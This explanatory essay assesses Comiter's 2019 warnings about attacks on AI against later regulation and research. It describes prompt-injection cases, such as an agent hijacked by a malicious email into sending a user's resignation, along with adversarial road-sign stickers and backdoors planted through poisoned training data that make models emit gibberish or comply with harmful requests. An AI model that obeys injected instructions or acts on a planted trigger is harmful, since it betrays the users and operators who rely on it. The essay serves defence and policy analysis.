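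To help detect attacks, the suggestions that accompany NIST's framework, in a copy hosted by myctrl.tools, include counting unusual events and measuring how long testers take to get past a system's defences. Such figures could help the operator of a content filter notice a user who uploads the same image a hundred times, but they help less with a single well-prepared attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reported NIST's warning that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data, which makes them hard to spot.

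The Act's incident rules differ from Comiter's mainly in timing. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers need not report an attack under that article if somebody notices it before it does such harm, although operators of similar systems might want to know about it. Comiter's plans would start as soon as an operator saw signs of an attack.

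Shared vulnerability maps have made the least progress. The NIST Core recommends that an organisation keep an inventory of its AI systems and monitor the pre-trained models it uses. An organisation that also recorded each system's training data would have most of what Comiter wanted, but NIST does not ask it to combine these records. And one organisation's map would not show which other companies depend on the same supplier.

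The AI Act could supply some of the missing information. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the content they used for training. An outsider could compare the summaries to find models with common sources, but an attacker can also use them to start collecting similar data. Comiter wanted companies to hide some of the information they would have to disclose for a map that works across companies, and he did not discuss this conflict between his proposals.

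### Comiter's five areas under the AI Act

Comiter gave content filters and self-driving cars as examples of private uses risky enough for mandatory compliance. Neither falls under the EU AI Act's direct duties for high-risk systems.

Annex III does not list content filters, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, comes closer to addressing Comiter's concern. It requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, including how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service affect those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Altering an extremist video to get it past a filter could well count as such a risk, but the Act does not specifically require platforms to make their filters resistant to adversarial examples.

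Cars are in Section B of Annex I, which lists products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. When the Commission writes new technical rules for vehicles under the existing safety laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. A carmaker's duty to protect its AI against doctored signs will therefore depend on those rules. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group. For machinery, the Commission must go further and write the high-risk requirements into the rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment. Section B also includes airport security equipment, which covers Comiter's other example of a human task handed to AI.

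The EU AI Act partly addresses Comiter's warning about "monocultures", in which many firms depend on one supplier. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run adversarial tests on them and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties fall on the supplier, where a single weakness could affect many customers. They do not cover smaller models, even widely used ones.

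The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The firmest US rules on AI security, by contrast, are for the military. A European defence ministry may write similar requirements into its own contracts, but the Act does not oblige it to.

The Act matches Comiter's proposal most closely on law enforcement. It classifies many police uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that identify people at a distance and systems that assess the reliability of evidence. Because the provider must secure the system, a small police force does not need the bargaining power or expert staff that Comiter feared it would lack. None of the American rules described above applies to local police departments. But the Act exempts systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, so the face-recognition lock that Comiter used to explain poisoning would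 probably fall outside the high-risk duties.

For civil society, the Act limits surveillance directly. It bans untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and allows police to use live face recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. But where the Act permits face recognition, Article 15 pushes developers to make their systems work despite the patterned glasses that Comiter thought might protect dissidents.

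## Which of its predictions held up

Most of Comiter's claims are warnings about what an attacker could do rather than strict forecasts, and a warning can be sound even if nobody carries out the attack. The table lists eight claims that later evidence could test.

| Claim | How he put it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can patch the weakness | Forecast for "the foreseeable future" | Held up, though his explanation did not |
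| Tape on stop signs could cripple a city's traffic | Warning | Some cars are vulnerable, but the citywide effect is unsupported |
| One-click tools would put attacks in anyone's reach | Forecast | Right about access, mostly wrong about the tools |
| Extremists would be the first to attack content filters this way | Forecast ("likely") | Open |
| Poisoning would end indiscriminate data collection | Tentative forecast ("may soon") | Wrong, though the danger is real |
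| A shared model spreads one weakness to all its users | Warning | Largely right, but too absolute |
| Militaries would attack each other's AI | Expectation and recommendation | Open |
| People would use attacks to escape surveillance | Hope and recommendation | Open |

### No patch, but much stronger defences

Comiter's main examples were image classifiers, whereas much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection. Prompt injection counts as an input attack in his scheme because the attacker hides instructions in a language model's input without changing the model.

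In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reached much the same conclusion as Comiter in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it by writing queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's instructions and any document it is given as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Comiter recommended much the same judgement in his suitability test.

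The same month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Defences have nevertheless improved greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in internal tests, up from 96.23 percent, which reduces the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. OpenAI had also used its automated attacker to train the model, so the score may overstate the model's resistance. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

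Results like these depend heavily on the test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that only 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts on a fixed benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. In another test, an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic turned on extra safeguards. The company points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts.

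Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts when The Decoder wrote about it, but 4.8 percent in Anthropic's September figures, which included 670 new attacks. Other test conditions may have changed too. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain many unnoticed repeats of one attack.

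Developers still pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a three-week public contest, sponsored by several leading laboratories, with large prizes for prompt injections against working AI agents.

Comiter was right that no patch would come, but his explanation has held up poorly. He wrote that AI matches patterns and "possesses no knowledge, no thought, and no intelligence". That is hard to say of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the weakness came from a lack of knowledge, more capable models should resist attacks better. But in Anthropic's coding test, the attacker succeeded in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and only seven against the less powerful Sonnet 5. This is only one piece of evidence,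 because the attacker had trained against earlier Claude models and may have suited some targets better than others.

David C agrees with Comiter that a model doesn't understand text as a person does. But his main argument, that the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, would apply to a much more intelligent system too, since even people who understand what they read fall for scams.

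### Tape on stop signs

Comiter wrote that tape at a city's largest intersections would bring its transport system "to its knees". Part of this claim was already credible, because a month before his report appeared, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They tested four recent car models from popular US brands, using stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on publicly available AI models, as a real attacker probably would.

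Researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, running each three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which kept the same model of car from detecting a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that had introduced the attacks. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, the source of Comiter's tape example, but that method failed in its nine other combinations. Comiter had written that attacks built on a copy of a model transfer easily to the original, but they seldom did in these tests.

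Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car must fool it at every moment when it might recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign needs to work only once. Hiding a sign, as Comiter's attacker does, may therefore be harder than faking one.

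Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the one car that failed had it.

The tests took place at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park and measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it stopped. Comiter's scenario requires the same tape to fool many different cars, which these results make unlikely. A sticker that always works against one popular car model is still a serious problem for its owners.

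### Attack tools and content filters

Comiter expected simple apps to let anyone carry out attacks, but the road-sign attacks have not become that easy. Wang and colleagues tested methods from three teams. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang's group had to rebuild the attacks from the papers and consult the inventors.

Language models also made attacks accessible by letting attackers write hostile instructions in ordinary language. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. The applicant needs neither an app nor any knowledge of machine learning. Criminals are also developing specialised tools for use against AI agents, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

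*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Only about 3 percent of the attempts worked. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low success rate offers less protection when the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time.

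Comiter also expected future extremist groups to be the first to use AI attacks on content filters, but one of his own examples suggests they may have little reason to while cruder methods work. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company needed other techniques for the remaining 300,000. People had re-cut the footage or filmed it off a screen, which requires no machine learning.

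That doesn't refute the forecast. Since such attacks set off no alarm, it would be hard to know who was first.

### Poisoned data and shared models

In 2019 Comiter wrote that AI developers collected all the data they could, and that poisoning attacks might soon make this "a quaint relic of a simpler time". The opposite happened. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models on large amounts of untrusted data as common practice, and much of that data comes from the public web. Comiter had himself named the main reason, which is that more data usually makes a better model.

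The same study gives developers good reason to worry. Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added poisoned documents to the training data to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.

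For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be impractical for a very large dataset. If a fixed number is enough, a developer who collects more of the web gives attackers more places to plant documents without increasing the number they need. This is a stronger argument against indiscriminate collection than any Comiter had.

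The study has limits. Gibberish does little harm, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In a separate test of a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The largest model was also small by the standards of leading developers. But the team also tested a more dangerous backdoor by poisoning the examples used in a later stage of training. Its trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

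Comiter's warning about "monocultures" has held up better than his forecast about data. Anthropic describes how an attacker could send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every AI agent that summarises it for a user. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models and on 21 of the 41 behaviours they tested, so a weakness can affect the customers of more than one supplier.

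However, an attack that works on one model does not always work on others. The same competition produced 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but on none of the closed models. How a company uses a model also matters. Claude Opus 4.6, which failed so often with a graphical interface, blocked all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Comiter recognised that sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because one company can invest more in protection. When OpenAI strengthened the agent in its Atlas browser, every Atlas user got the new version.

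### Military and protective uses

Comiter expected AI to be critical in the next major war and urged the United States to develop attacks on its rivals' systems. As evidence, he cited programs such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, and a research effort to make AI harder to deceive. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to protect its AI against poisoning and tampering. This shows that the US military takes the threat seriously, but not that any military has carried out such an attack.

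Public evidence may never settle the question. Comiter thought a military with a working attack would save it for moments of extreme importance, to avoid revealing it. If he was right, outsiders would hear nothing for long periods whether or not such attacks exist.

He also wanted human rights organisations to promote attacks on face recognition, and described patterned glasses as "universally successful" at degrading the best systems of the time. The road-sign results are a reason for caution, because a pattern that works on researchers' models may fail on a commercial product. The risk is also greater than with road signs, because a dissident cannot safely test the glasses against the state's cameras and may go to prison if they fail. The road-sign results do not show whether people have protected themselves this way.

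### What the report left out

In most of Comiter's examples, an AI system mislabels something. Understandably, he did not foresee language models as targets, since the term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022. The closest he came was a brief mention of voice assistants that act on sounds people can't hear.

Comiter's omission of agents matters more, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever powers the user has given it. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

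Comiter's two categories also fit attacks on AI agents less neatly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one of the targets was an agent's memory. Corrupting an agent's memory resembles poisoning because the damage lasts, but it happens after training.

The other large gap is theft as an end in itself. Comiter worried about stolen models mainly because they could help attackers design attacks, and did not consider that a thief might want the model itself. OpenAI now encrypts stored copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them, as he recommended, but it does so because of the model's own capabilities. Private data can also be the goal, and Gray Swan's contests test for leaks of it, along with unintended payments and the destruction of data.

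### AI attacks and software bugs

Others soon questioned how much Comiter's sharp distinction between AI attacks and ordinary software bugs should matter in practice. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) argued that the usual practices for disclosing and managing vulnerabilities could also help with AI. In July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford University held an expert workshop on how far standard cybersecurity processes could handle AI vulnerabilities (CSET, 2023).

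Some of those processes clearly work. Wang and colleagues reported the stop-sign weakness privately to the carmaker, as they would a bug. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, the company retrained its browser agent and sent out the update like a software patch. The update made those attacks harder but didn't remove the underlying weakness, so it was a patch in a weaker sense than Comiter meant.

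Many of the most useful defences are ordinary software design. David C recommends that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger. Ignoring this rule is a mistake that developers can fix, even though nobody can fix the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Comiter's claim therefore holds for the model but not for the system around it. He accepted that ordinary security would make some attacks harder, but apart from keeping people involved, he gave little attention to limiting what a fooled system can do.

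The history of SQL injection also weakens the contrast. Security specialists described the attack in the 1990s, and developers could prevent it, but it peaked only around 2010 because few websites had used the available protection. David C fears that developers will be just as slow to design for prompt injection.
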